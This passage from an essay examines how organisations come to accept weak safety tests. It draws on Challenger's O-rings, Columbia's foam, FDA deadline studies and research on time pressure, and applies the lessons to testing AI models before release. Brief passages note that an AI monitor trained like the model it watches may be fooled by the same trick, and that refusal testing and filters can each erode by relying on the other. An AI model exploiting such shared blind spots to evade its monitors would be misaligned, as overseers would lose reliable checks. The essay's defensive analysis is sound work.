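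Perkin-Elmer's technicians and the rig crew each got a bad result and found a reason to disbelieve it. They could have tested those reasons, as the FDA expects drug companies to do. Perkin-Elmer could have measured how inaccurate its other instruments were, as the board did in 1990, and the crew could have checked whether the kill line was blocked. If AI testers suspect that a test a model failed was unrealistic, they can rewrite the unrealistic part and see whether the model still fails.

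The Mars engineers made a different mistake. They had no bad result to explain away, but they repaired the test equipment and kept a result they had obtained while it was broken. An AI company could easily do the same with the program that grades a model's answers. Suppose engineers discover, two days before a launch, that the program has been skipping every answer in Portuguese. They fix it in an hour, and a quick trial shows that it now grades answers in Portuguese. But the model's earlier passing results still leave out the skipped answers, and the testers have to grade them all before anyone can rely on those results.

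## Why do careful teams accept a weak test?

Experienced staff at Perkin-Elmer and on the Deepwater Horizon ran tests, discussed the results and still reached the wrong conclusions. Organisational researchers trying to explain how this happens have argued most about the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. NASA lost both after years of warnings, and the inquiries published the memos, briefing slides and testimony.

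### Challenger's seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The second ring was a backup in case the first leaked.

The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, traced the fault back to a test in 1977. Engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The case was strong enough, but the joint opened slightly, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Thiokol did not think this would cause much trouble and planned no further test to check. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called the design unacceptable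 in memos to their superior, and the commission found no reply.

In 1980 a review committee asked NASA for stronger tests of the shuttle's motors, including firing them at a range of temperatures and bursting a case with one ring removed. NASA answered that the tests it had already run or planned were enough, and the shuttle first flew the next year.

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
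|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had burned 1.3 mm into a first ring | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 | The second ring might not work once the joint opened | Stopped rating the joint as having a backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984 | Gas had damaged first rings in two joints | Calculated a worst case of 2.3 mm and kept flying |
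| January 1985 | Soot had passed the first ring on the coldest launch so far | Called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A first ring had lost 4.3 mm and never sealed, and gas had reached the second | Imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it six times in a row |

The 1984 calculation looked reassuring because a ring with 2.4 mm missing had held in the laboratory, though this left a margin of only about 5%. The calculation also assumed that the ring would seal, and in April 1985 a ring in the nozzle joint failed to do so. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that this should have cast doubt on the same analysis for the joints between segments. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's project manager for the boosters, said he had thought the damage to a second ring was a new problem, unlike the familiar damage to first rings.

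One of the tests was probably making the damage worse. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between the rings to check for leaks. At low pressure, insulating putty could hold the air and hide a bad ring, so NASA and Thiokol raised the pressure. The higher pressure made holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas could reach the rings through them. At the nozzle joints, the share of flights with seal problems rose from 12% to 56% after the first increase and 88% after the second. Managers knew about the holes but kept the higher pressure because it made the leak test more reliable.

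### The repair team of 1985

After the cold launch of January 1985, Thiokol tested how well the rubber ring sprang back when a joint opened. At 38°C (100°F) the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 24°C it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 10°C it had not regained it after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In flight, the ring had to seal within a fraction of a second. Thiokol wrote up the results in June and described them to Marshall in a letter in August.

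On 31 July, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice-president that the company could lose a flight if it didn't immediately assign a team to the problem. On 19 August, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the shuttle was safe to fly as long as the joints passed their leak checks and met a few other conditions. Thiokol announced a task force the next day.

Only eight to ten engineers were really committed to the work. Bob Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, opened his 1 October report with "HELP!" and complained that the task force was "constantly being delayed by every possible means". Colleagues in manufacturing and quality control had other work, people in other departments resisted, and the team was producing more paperwork than data. By December the team had run one hot-gas test, and early results suggested that it needed to redesign the test chamber.

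That month, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Brian Russell, who wrote the internal request, told the commission he did so "because I was asked to do it". Marshall wanted old problems off the list. Its staff then recorded the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called a mistake. As a result, nobody raised it as an open constraint in the reviews for Challenger's last flight.

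### Asked to prove that it would fail

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about −3°C (26°F) at launch the next morning. No shuttle had flown with its rings below 12°C (53°F). In a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers explained their worries, and Bob Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 12°C. Mulloy disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

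Thiokol's staff left the call for about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnie Thompson argued their case again, with photographs and a sketch, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend the launch. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching.

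Normally, Thiokol had to defend its claim that the boosters were ready. That night, Boisjoly felt, the engineers had to prove they were not. Lund remembered it the same way and said, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." There was hardly any evidence about such cold launches. That was a reason to wait if Thiokol had to show that the launch was safe, but it left the company with no case if it had to show that the launch was dangerous.

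The engineers had better evidence than they used. Someone on the call pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on a launch at 24°C, and the flights with damage showed no clear pattern with temperature until the undamaged flights were included. Damage occurred on 3 of the 20 flights at 19°C (66°F) or above and on all four at 17°C (63°F) or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 24 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. That figure overstates the case a little because the temperature cutoff was chosen after seeing the results, but it is far more persuasive than photographs of blackened grease. The commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done such an analysis.

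Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to tell the officials in charge of the launch about the argument. The commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

### Did people break the rules or follow them?

The Rogers Commission gave a chapter of its Challenger report to NASA's launch schedule. NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, but the commission found that nine flights in 1985 had already strained the agency's resources. Many contract workers at the launch site had worked 72 hours a week or more. NASA held the main readiness review for Challenger while the previous shuttle was still in orbit, and four days after the review, inspectors found new O-ring damage from that flight. In a recommendation reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the commission wrote of "relentless pressure"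 to fly more often. But it questioned under oath everyone with a key role in the launch decision and found no sign that anyone outside NASA had pushed for a launch that day.

The commission also blamed individuals. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the commission's finding that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed to tell senior officials or act promptly.

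The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the same events for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and concluded instead that most of the managers had followed NASA's rules. Waivers were a normal procedure, and engineers had analysed each new kind of damage before accepting it. But each acceptance became the starting point for the next decision, so the meaning of "acceptable" gradually changed. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from what they expected because nothing has yet gone wrong.

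*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* explains that she also described "structural secrecy", in which the layers of an organisation keep people from seeing what others know. After the cold launch of January 1985, Marshall's managers saw an 18-page briefing that included a warning about low temperatures. By the time it reached NASA's top review, it was a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. Nobody needed to hide anything, because each level was supposed to summarise for the next.

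The two accounts overlap. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the repeated flights to Russian roulette, in which each survival seemed to justify lower standards. Vaughan thought production pressure had shaped what people regarded as normal. The accounts differ over whether managers knew they were taking an improper risk.

The history of the seals mostly supports Vaughan's account. At nearly every step somebody wrote down a technical reason for flying, and Boisjoly had been comfortable with flights in normal temperatures. The conference call fits it less well, since both Boisjoly and Lund said the call reversed the usual practice. Closing an unsolved problem on request is also hard to describe as following the rules. The difference matters for the remedy, because more time would have helped Thiokol's small repair team but done much less for reviewers who already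 believed that burned seals were acceptable.

### Columbia's foam

NASA required that the shuttle's external fuel tank shed no debris, because even light impacts could damage the heat shield. Foam insulation came off anyway. After the first flight, in 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 heat shield tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 flights with available pictures. As shuttles kept landing safely, engineers and managers came to treat foam damage as a repair job between flights. They called it "in-family", their term for a problem they had seen before and believed they understood.

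In October 2002, a piece of foam about 30 centimetres long broke off near the front of the tank and hit a booster. Analysts recommended classing this as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required NASA to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Managers instead assigned a study due on 5 December, after the next shuttle's scheduled launch on 10 November. They later postponed the study until after Columbia's flight.

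They justified the next launch with a slide that called the tank "safe to fly with no new concerns (and no added risk)". The board found two of the supporting statements false and the rest very weak. The claim that foam was no more likely to fall off than before also meant that it was just as likely to. The board estimated that foam came off this part of the tank on about 10% of flights, which gave about a 19% chance of it happening at least once in the next two. Investigators now know of six earlier cases in which foam came off there without destroying the shuttle. As with clean runs of an AI model, six harmless cases are still consistent with a high risk, in this case a 39% chance of disaster each time foam comes off.

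NASA also had a deadline. In 2001 it had told Congress that it would launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, according to SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*. NASA distributed a screensaver that counted down to the date. If the flight after the October foam strike had been delayed past early December 2002, NASA would have missed its target for Node 2, and a station crew would have stayed in orbit beyond the crew's 180-day limit. The board concluded only that the schedule "appears to have influenced" the managers, who were also used to thinking of foam as harmless.

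Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and foam from the same place struck its left wing. Analysts saw the impact on film the next day. In 1988, after debris hit the shuttle Atlantis, mission control had asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. Columbia carried no arm on this flight, and its managers declined to order an inspection or request pictures of the shuttle in orbit. The engineers again had to show there was a danger, but they needed the pictures to do it. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and Columbia broke up, killing all seven people on board.

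The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the Challenger and Columbia accidents under the heading of normalisation of deviance. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan largely wrote that chapter, so it is not independent support for her theory. NASA's records are better evidence, since its staff had described foam as "in-family" long before she analysed the Columbia accident.

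### Drift towards the limits

Jens Rasmussen, a safety researcher, offered a more general explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). An organisation can fail because it costs too much to run, because its staff have more work than they can manage, or because it has an accident. Managers see the costs every month and staff feel the workload every day, so both keep finding small ways to save money or effort, such as shortening a check or dropping a form. They rarely see how close the organisation is to an accident, so these changes gradually make one more likely.

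Backup safeguards can hide this drift. If one safeguard stops working while another still works, nothing happens, and people learn that they can do without the first. An AI company might shorten its tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests because a separate filter blocks them. If the filter team then relaxes because the model refuses such requests anyway, each team has sensibly reduced its own work by relying on the other's.

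Rasmussen drew on accidents such as that of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which sank in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. Such cases show that drift describes some accidents well, but they are weaker evidence that it causes most accidents, because investigators start from a disaster and trace the steps that led to it. An organisation that took the same shortcuts and later restored its checks would probably never be investigated.

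### Near misses that look like successes

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested part of this explanation in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge the manager of an imaginary spacecraft project who, under time pressure, skipped a review by colleagues and an investigation of a possible design fault. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, the fault appeared but the spacecraft survived because of where the sun happened to be, and in a third, the spacecraft was lost. People rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free success, and lower after the loss, although his decisions were the same each time.

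*How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, 2011) describes another experiment, in which people decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely sandstorm. All knew that a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Three quarters of those who heard that the rover had survived earlier storms chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

Surviving a danger can be evidence that it is smaller than people feared, but the participants in this experiment felt more comfortable taking the risk even though they accepted the 40% figure. Thiokol's managers had a similar experience each time a shuttle came back with burned seals, though they had years of training and much more at stake than people playing a game.

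People can learn from near misses if the danger is obvious. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied American airlines between 1990 and 2007. The airlines became safer after accidents and after incidents with clear signs of danger, but not after incidents that seemed harmless. An AI company might therefore learn little from a faulty model that a filter happened to contain, unless somebody described what would have happened without the filter.

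### Too busy to prevent the next problem

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), management researchers Nelson Repenning and John Sterman explained how overloaded teams get stuck. A team that falls behind can work longer hours and skip maintenance and training, or it can improve its methods. Skipping maintenance gives quick results but causes damage later. Improving methods takes time away from current work before it brings any benefit. A team under pressure therefore tends to skip maintenance, which makes its work harder and increases the pressure.

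Suppose a test team has 200 hours a week and spends 150 on testing and 50 on upkeep, such as writing new questions and repairing its software. Before a launch, it moves all 200 hours to testing and completes a third more tests. But without upkeep, each test takes 2% longer every week. After 15 weeks, the team completes no more tests than it did before the change, and it has no time left for upkeep. If it goes back to spending 50 hours on upkeep, its output immediately falls by a quarter, probably just before another launch.

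When pressure produces more tests at first, managers can easily conclude, mistakenly, that the team had been too relaxed. Repenning and Sterman called this a self-confirming error, because the extra pressure hides the real cause of the later decline.

Much of their evidence came from detailed studies of companies, including two improvement programmes at a car manufacturer, one that succeeded and one that largely failed. These cases make the process believable but cannot show how common it is. Thiokol's task force fits the pattern, because the company kept delivering boosters while the people who could have fixed the joint struggled to get help from colleagues busy with other work.

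### Speaking up, and being heard

Many employees keep quiet about problems at work. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed a small sample of 40 people for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% remembered feeling unable at least once to raise an important concern with their boss. Their most common fear was being seen as troublemakers or complainers. A superior's behaviour can make a big difference. In an experiment by Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014), 55 medical students assisted a surgeon in a simulated operation. When the surgeon had encouraged questions, 82% spoke up about a staged mistake, compared with 30% when the surgeon had discouraged them.

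Safety figures are also misleading when people don't report problems. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units and found that the better-led ones reported more medication errors, probably because their nurses were more willing to admit mistakes. An AI team that reports many odd test results may likewise be safer than one that reports none.

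Challenger, however, launched even though Boisjoly and Thompson had objected in front of the managers making the decision. Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping boosters, but when the commission asked whether he had said so, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." Encouraging staff to speak would have helped only if somebody with the power to stop the launch had heard them and been required to answer. The AI researchers who have taken their worries to journalists may have the same problem.

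### What surveys of safety can measure

Safety culture means an organisation's shared habits and priorities around danger. The term became common after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986. Safety climate is a narrower term for what employees currently believe about the importance of safety in their workplace. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, typically asking questions such as whether managers would stop work to deal with a hazard even if the work was behind schedule.

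In *Workplace Safety* (2009), Christian and colleagues combined the results of 90 studies. Groups with a better safety climate had fewer accidents and injuries. The correlation was about −0.39, which accounts for roughly 15% of these differences between groups. For the views of individual employees, the correlation was only about −0.14, which accounts for 2%. This suggests that a survey is more informative about a team as a whole than about any one member.

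Injuries may also worsen a company's safety climate, since people who have just seen a colleague get hurt are likely to think less of their company's safety. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus et al., 2010) found that injuries predicted a company's later safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. Managers' commitment to safety predicted injuries more reliably than anything else the surveys measured.

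Most of these studies counted ordinary injuries such as falls and cuts, which happen often enough to analyse. Rare disasters can have different causes. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, executives were visiting the rig partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious personal injury. So a survey that predicts falls in a factory may not help much to predict whether an AI lab will release a dangerous model.

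Critics also complain that the concept of safety culture is so vague that investigators can blame it for any disaster. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board defined organisational culture as the values, norms, beliefs and practices that govern how an institution functions, and concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. The conclusion is plausible, but the definition covers almost everything people do at work. The board also already knew the flight had ended in disaster when it began looking for faults in the culture.

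*Safety Culture Assessment: A Mission Impossible?* (Stian Antonsen, 2009) compares assessments of the safety culture on Snorre A, a Norwegian oil platform, from before and after a dangerous gas blowout in 2004. A survey before the blowout had given a favourable picture, but investigators afterwards found serious weaknesses. The case is a good reason not to rely on such a survey alone, though one platform cannot show that these surveys are generally useless.

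Records of what people did would be harder to dispute than their opinions. An AI company could count how often it shortened a planned retest, how many failed tests it blamed on the test itself, and how long staff waited for an answer to a written warning. Such figures would have looked bad at NASA well before the Challenger accident. In April 1984, NASA's deputy administrator ordered a review of the booster joints, and the final response came 15 months after Thiokol sent its plan for the work.

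### Borrowing from reactors and aircraft

In 2026 a former OpenAI safety employee called the company's safety culture broken and urged Silicon Valley to rely on experts from nuclear engineering and aviation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful*, these experts would help "ensure that no single machine failure or human error would result in tragedy". The article does not name the employee or list specific methods, so it is only weak evidence about OpenAI, but the proposal is worth considering separately from the accusation.

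The nuclear industry's rule about who has to prove what should carry over well to AI companies. A plant's operator has to show that the plant is safe before starting it, and nobody else has to show that it will fail. If an AI company adopted the same rule, an unfinished retest would count against a launch, however little evidence of danger the testers had found.

Reporting systems like aviation's should work for AI companies too. Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation staff have been able to report mistakes and close calls confidentially to NASA, with some protection from penalties. AI companies could share failed tests and close calls in a similar way, though they would probably want to keep some details from rivals and attackers.

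Protection against single failures is harder to copy. A second safeguard helps most when it does not fail for the same reason as the first. Challenger had two O-rings in each booster joint, but both stiffened in the cold and loosened as the joint opened. If an AI company uses one model to monitor another and both were trained on similar data, the same trick may work on both. Engineers would have to test the safeguards together, under the conditions most likely to defeat them all at once.

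Experience is also less useful in AI. An aircraft type may fly for decades, so engineers can learn from millions of flights, while a leading AI model may last only months before a more capable one replaces it. A long record of safe use with the old model is weak evidence about dangerous abilities that only the new one has.

NASA already had many of the methods an AI company might borrow. It kept a list of critical parts, required backups, held formal readiness reviews and tracked unsolved faults. Its managers still launched Challenger after a series of waivers. An AI company that copied these procedures would also need someone outside the launch team with the power to refuse a waiver.

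## Does time pressure measurably reduce safety?

Inquiries after disasters can establish that a team was short of time, but they start from cases that went wrong. To measure what time pressure usually does, researchers need records of many projects, including those that ended well, and a way to tell which were hurried. Such records exist for new medicines, workplace injuries, protein research and commercial software. In most of the studies that use them, hurried work turned out somewhat worse, though it is harder to establish that the hurry was the cause.

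### Why hurried projects can look worse than they are

Suppose a company launches 50 simple products and 50 complicated ones. Serious faults turn up in 2% of the simple products and 10% of the complicated ones. Complicated products also tend to run late, so the company rushes the tests of 40 complicated products and only 10 simple ones.

Even if hurrying did no harm, the hurried products would have a fault rate of about 8.4%, against 3.6% for the others. Anyone who simply compared the two groups would conclude that hurrying more than doubles the risk.

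The error can also make shorter testing look safer than it is. A sensible manager might shorten the tests only for products that look safe. Those products would then have fewer faults than the rest, even if longer tests would have caught some of those faults.

Statisticians call a hidden difference like this a confounder. Researchers can adjust for the confounders they can measure, such as how complicated a product is. To deal with the others, they look for pressure unrelated to the product, such as a deadline set by the calendar, or for people who do the same work without the pressure. Setting deadlines at random would give more convincing evidence, but few companies or regulators would agree to it.

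### Drugs approved just before a legal deadline

In 1992 the US Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies and in return gave it deadlines for reviewing new drugs. The agency had to finish 90% of reviews on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars for staff. Once a review was late, it no longer counted towards the target, so the agency had much less reason to hurry it.

The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made its decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008, and estimated how likely a drug still under review was to be approved in each month. Urgent drugs had a six-month deadline, and approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had become nearly twelve times less likely. Before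 1992, approvals in the sixth month had been unusually rare. When Congress shortened the deadline for ordinary drugs from twelve months to ten in 1997, approvals in the tenth month jumped as well, though the drugs themselves seem unlikely to have become ready two months sooner.

The effect on safety is more disputed. In *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with other new drugs. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. They initially reported such problems for 14% of the deadline drugs and 3% of the others.

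The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted his team had missed four or five warnings, but said the agency's records were also missing many. He released his raw data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*, the corrected figures were 15% of the 88 drugs approved soon before deadlines and 5% of the 226 others.

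Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. But the dispute over a handful of records mattered, because if just three of the 13 drugs belonged in the other group, the gap would no longer pass the usual test of statistical significance.

In their 2012 follow-up, Carpenter and colleagues studied 337 drugs and controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status, the year and the company's experience. The odds of a later black-box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. They also found signs that deadlines cut short the final discussions, in which the agency settles the drug's label and the plans for managing its risks.

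Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this too in *Time Enough for Safety*. They corrected what they called clear errors, added other possible confounders and found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist defending his agency's record, and Carpenter was defending his own earlier paper. The evidence on timing is strong, but the evidence on safety depends on few bad outcomes and on which adjustments seem reasonable. Drugs with simple, convincing evidence may also be approved early, leaving the less clear cases to be decided near the deadline, and measures of novelty capture only part of that difference.

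### The December surge

Reviewers also rush to meet deadlines that the law doesn't set. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected more than 8,000 drug approvals from the United States, Europe and Asia. Regulators granted 18.6% of them in December, more than double the average for other months. They also approved more drugs in the last days of each month.

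No country is known to judge its drug regulators on how many drugs they approve by the end of the calendar year. The FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September, so an official quota would have caused a rush in September. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers simply want to finish their pending work before January.

To measure safety, the researchers counted the side-effect reports that American and European authorities hold for each drug. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The European estimate is 18%, with a margin of error from about 6% to 32%. The American estimate is 23% but less precise, with a margin from roughly zero to 50%.

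Popular drugs get more reports because more people take them, but the difference remained when Cohen and colleagues adjusted for the size of the American market. December drugs were also no more novel than others, which makes it less likely that regulators save their hardest cases for the end of the year. In years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in December, each December drug had more reports, as one would expect if a heavier workload led to hastier reviews.

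The most persuasive check uses national holidays. American regulators approved more drugs than usual in the week before Thanksgiving, and the drugs approved that week had more reported side effects. European approvals in the same week showed neither pattern. Any hidden difference between drugs that explained this contrast would have to follow the American holiday calendar.

Another check fits the theory less well. Companies might time applications for their riskiest drugs so that the decisions fall in the December rush. The researchers used application dates to work out when each American decision was due, and found that drugs due in December had no more reports than others. This suggests that companies do not time their applications this way. But if December reviews are worse, drugs due in December should have slightly more reports on average, because some of them are reviewed in the rush.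 The effect may have been too small to detect, or the rush may mainly have harmed drugs that were due at some other time.

Reviewers could also finish pending applications by rejecting drugs. Cohen and colleagues suggest that they approve them instead because everybody can see an approval, while side effects may take years to appear and nobody sees the harm a rejection prevented. Companies and patients also complain about rejections. This resembles the problem of staff neglecting work their employer cannot measure, although no bonus is involved.

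The researchers estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. For the lower figure, they multiplied 77 drugs approved in December by 240 extra reports each and assumed that 7.6% of those reports involve deaths. Such reports name a suspected drug but do not prove that it caused the death, so the estimate of deaths is much less certain than the December surge. The estimate also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

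### Injuries and the stock market

Financial analysts predict how much profit a listed company will make per share, and investors can react badly if the company falls even slightly short. When eBay missed the forecast by one cent at the end of 2004, its shares fell 22%. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, asked whether companies' efforts to avoid such a miss make workers less safe.

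UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes a study that compared injury rates at two groups of companies. The first group met the earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents, and the second missed it or beat it comfortably. Earlier research had found that companies in the first group were more likely to have taken steps to raise their results to reach the target. The study used more than 35,000 yearly injury records from the US workplace safety regulator, covering workplaces at 868 companies from 2002 to 2011. A typical workplace had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees in the first group and 3.69 in the second.

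*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), the researchers' summary for CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the difference at roughly 12%. Injuries were more common where output per worker had risen and where companies had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. Both patterns are consistent with managers trying to reach a target.

The main weakness is that the researchers inferred pressure from whether a company narrowly beat its forecast, rather than observing it directly. A company that tried just as hard but missed by a cent went into the comparison group, which would make the effect look smaller. Bad management could also make a company both dangerous and likely to narrowly beat its forecast, which would make the effect look larger.

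Caskey and Ozel found that the link was weaker where injuries cost a company more: in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raised insurance costs more, and in companies that relied on government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Bad management alone would not obviously produce that pattern.

Another comparison comes from private equity firms, which buy whole companies, often with borrowed money, and hope to sell them later at a profit. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and colleagues, 2021) found a large and lasting fall in injuries after these firms bought companies listed on the stock market, although many people expect such owners to cut corners. The fall was between 11% and 15%, according to the University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*.

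This seems to contradict Caskey and Ozel only if all financial pressure has the same effect. A buyout removes the pressure to meet quarterly forecasts and often replaces it with pressure to have the company in good condition for a sale several years later. In an earlier draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018) found no such fall when the company was already private before the buyout, and linked the improvement to relief from the market's focus on short-term results.

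However, buyers do not choose companies at random. They may pick companies that were about to improve anyway, or make them look safer by sending dangerous jobs to contractors. The researchers argue against the second explanation because job losses after buyouts were concentrated in workplaces with low injury risk. They also found fewer safety violations, so the evidence of improvement does not depend only on companies reporting their own injuries honestly. But companies whose injuries fell more were also more likely to return to the stock market, so a planned sale may explain part of the change.

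Evidence from American coal mines is consistent with both studies. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry found that safety became much worse under publicly traded owners, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. They suggest this was because shareholders could not see clearly what managers were doing, and because private owners had closer ties to the local community. If so, faster work may not be the only reason safety declined.

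### Scientists racing to publish first

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) directly studies competition among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. The archive records how well each proposed shape fits the experimental data, so researchers can measure quality objectively.

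Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. The more promising proteins attracted more competitors, and teams finished them faster and produced worse structures. Important proteins may simply be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein also looked at scientists in large publicly funded projects whose job was to produce many structures and who had less to gain from publishing first. The pattern was weaker in these scientists' work, although they also worked on difficult proteins.

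The comparison would fail if those scientists also had better equipment for the difficult cases or chose different proteins. Still, it is one of the better attempts to separate the effect of a race from the difficulty of the task.

### Pressure on software teams

In *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time and Effort*, Nan and Harter (2009) studied projects at a large technology company. They expected moderate pressure to reduce the time and effort a project needed, and severe pressure to increase them again. Budget pressure had this U-shaped effect, but schedule pressure did not have a significant one.

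The study therefore isn't proof that moderate schedule pressure is good for software. It is even weaker evidence about safety, because the researchers held quality constant in their calculations and did not study it as an outcome. They suspected that clients' involvement in the projects had cancelled out some of the possible benefit of a tight schedule.

*Time pressure in software engineering* (Kuutila et al., 2020) reviewed 102 papers. Most of the better studies found that people under time pressure got more done but did lower-quality work. The same could plausibly happen in testing, since a hurried tester may complete more checks per hour but think less about each one. However, the studies measured different things in different ways, some of their results conflict, and the review gives no single figure for the loss of quality.

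### How the results compare

| Study | Data and comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn | 314 US drugs, approved near a deadline or at other times | Severe safety problems in 15% against 5% | About two dozen bad outcomes and disputed records |
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337 US drugs, with more adjustments | 3.3 times the odds of a black-box warning | FDA economists could not confirm the link |
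| Cohen and colleagues | US and European drugs, approved in December or other months | About 20% more reported side effects | Reports do not prove that a drug caused harm |
| Caskey and Ozel | 868 US companies, just meeting forecasts or not | About 12% more injuries | Pressure inferred from financial results |
| Cohn and colleagues | Listed US companies before and after buyouts | 11–15% fewer injuries | Buyers choose which companies to buy |
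| Gilje and Wittry | US coal mines with listed or private owners | Worse safety under listed owners | Owners differ in other ways |
| Hill and Stein | Protein structures with more or less competition | Faster work of lower quality | Important proteins may be harder to solve |
| Nan and Harter | Software projects at one company | No significant U-shaped effect of schedule pressure | Quality was not an outcome |
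| Kuutila and colleagues | Review of 102 papers on software | Usually more output and lower quality | Very different studies |

Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a clear effect than a null result, so the true effects may be smaller on average than those in the table. Still, the results from such different fields agree, which is some evidence that time pressure does harm. It seems to increase ordinary injuries and side effects by 10% or 20%. The estimates for severe drug problems are much larger, but they are also the least certain.

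### Which findings apply to AI testing?

The drug studies are the closest match to the situation at AI companies. A drug reviewer, like the person who decides whether to release a model, has to judge a finished product by a certain date, and the consequences of a mistake may not appear until much later. The December surge is especially relevant because nobody had ordered the reviewers to hurry. No public record shows an AI executive ordering a shorter retest, but the drug regulators' behaviour suggests that testing could suffer even without such an order.

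Drug reviewers, however, were checking the results of human trials that typically last five to ten years. Haste could make them miss a warning sign in the evidence, but it could not shorten the trials. A hurried AI tester may never collect the evidence, so the damage could be greater. But an AI company can often change or withdraw a model on its own servers within a day, which limits some kinds of harm. Nobody can therefore apply the 20% from the drug data to AI.

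The injury studies are most relevant to publicly traded AI developers, because quarterly forecasts could give their managers a reason to launch a model before a reporting period ends. The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker where injuries were expensive for the company. Much of the harm from a badly tested model would fall on outsiders, so AI companies may be more like the workplaces where the link was strong. This is an analogy, since Caskey and Ozel counted injuries to employees, which a company usually knows about.

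Hill and Stein's results are relevant to rivalry between AI labs because biologists and AI companies both gain from being first, and in both fields the most valuable projects attract the most competitors. The software results apply best to ordinary faults, which testers see often. They provide little evidence about rare failures, such as one that occurs once in ten thousand conversations with a model.

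### What a study of AI labs would need

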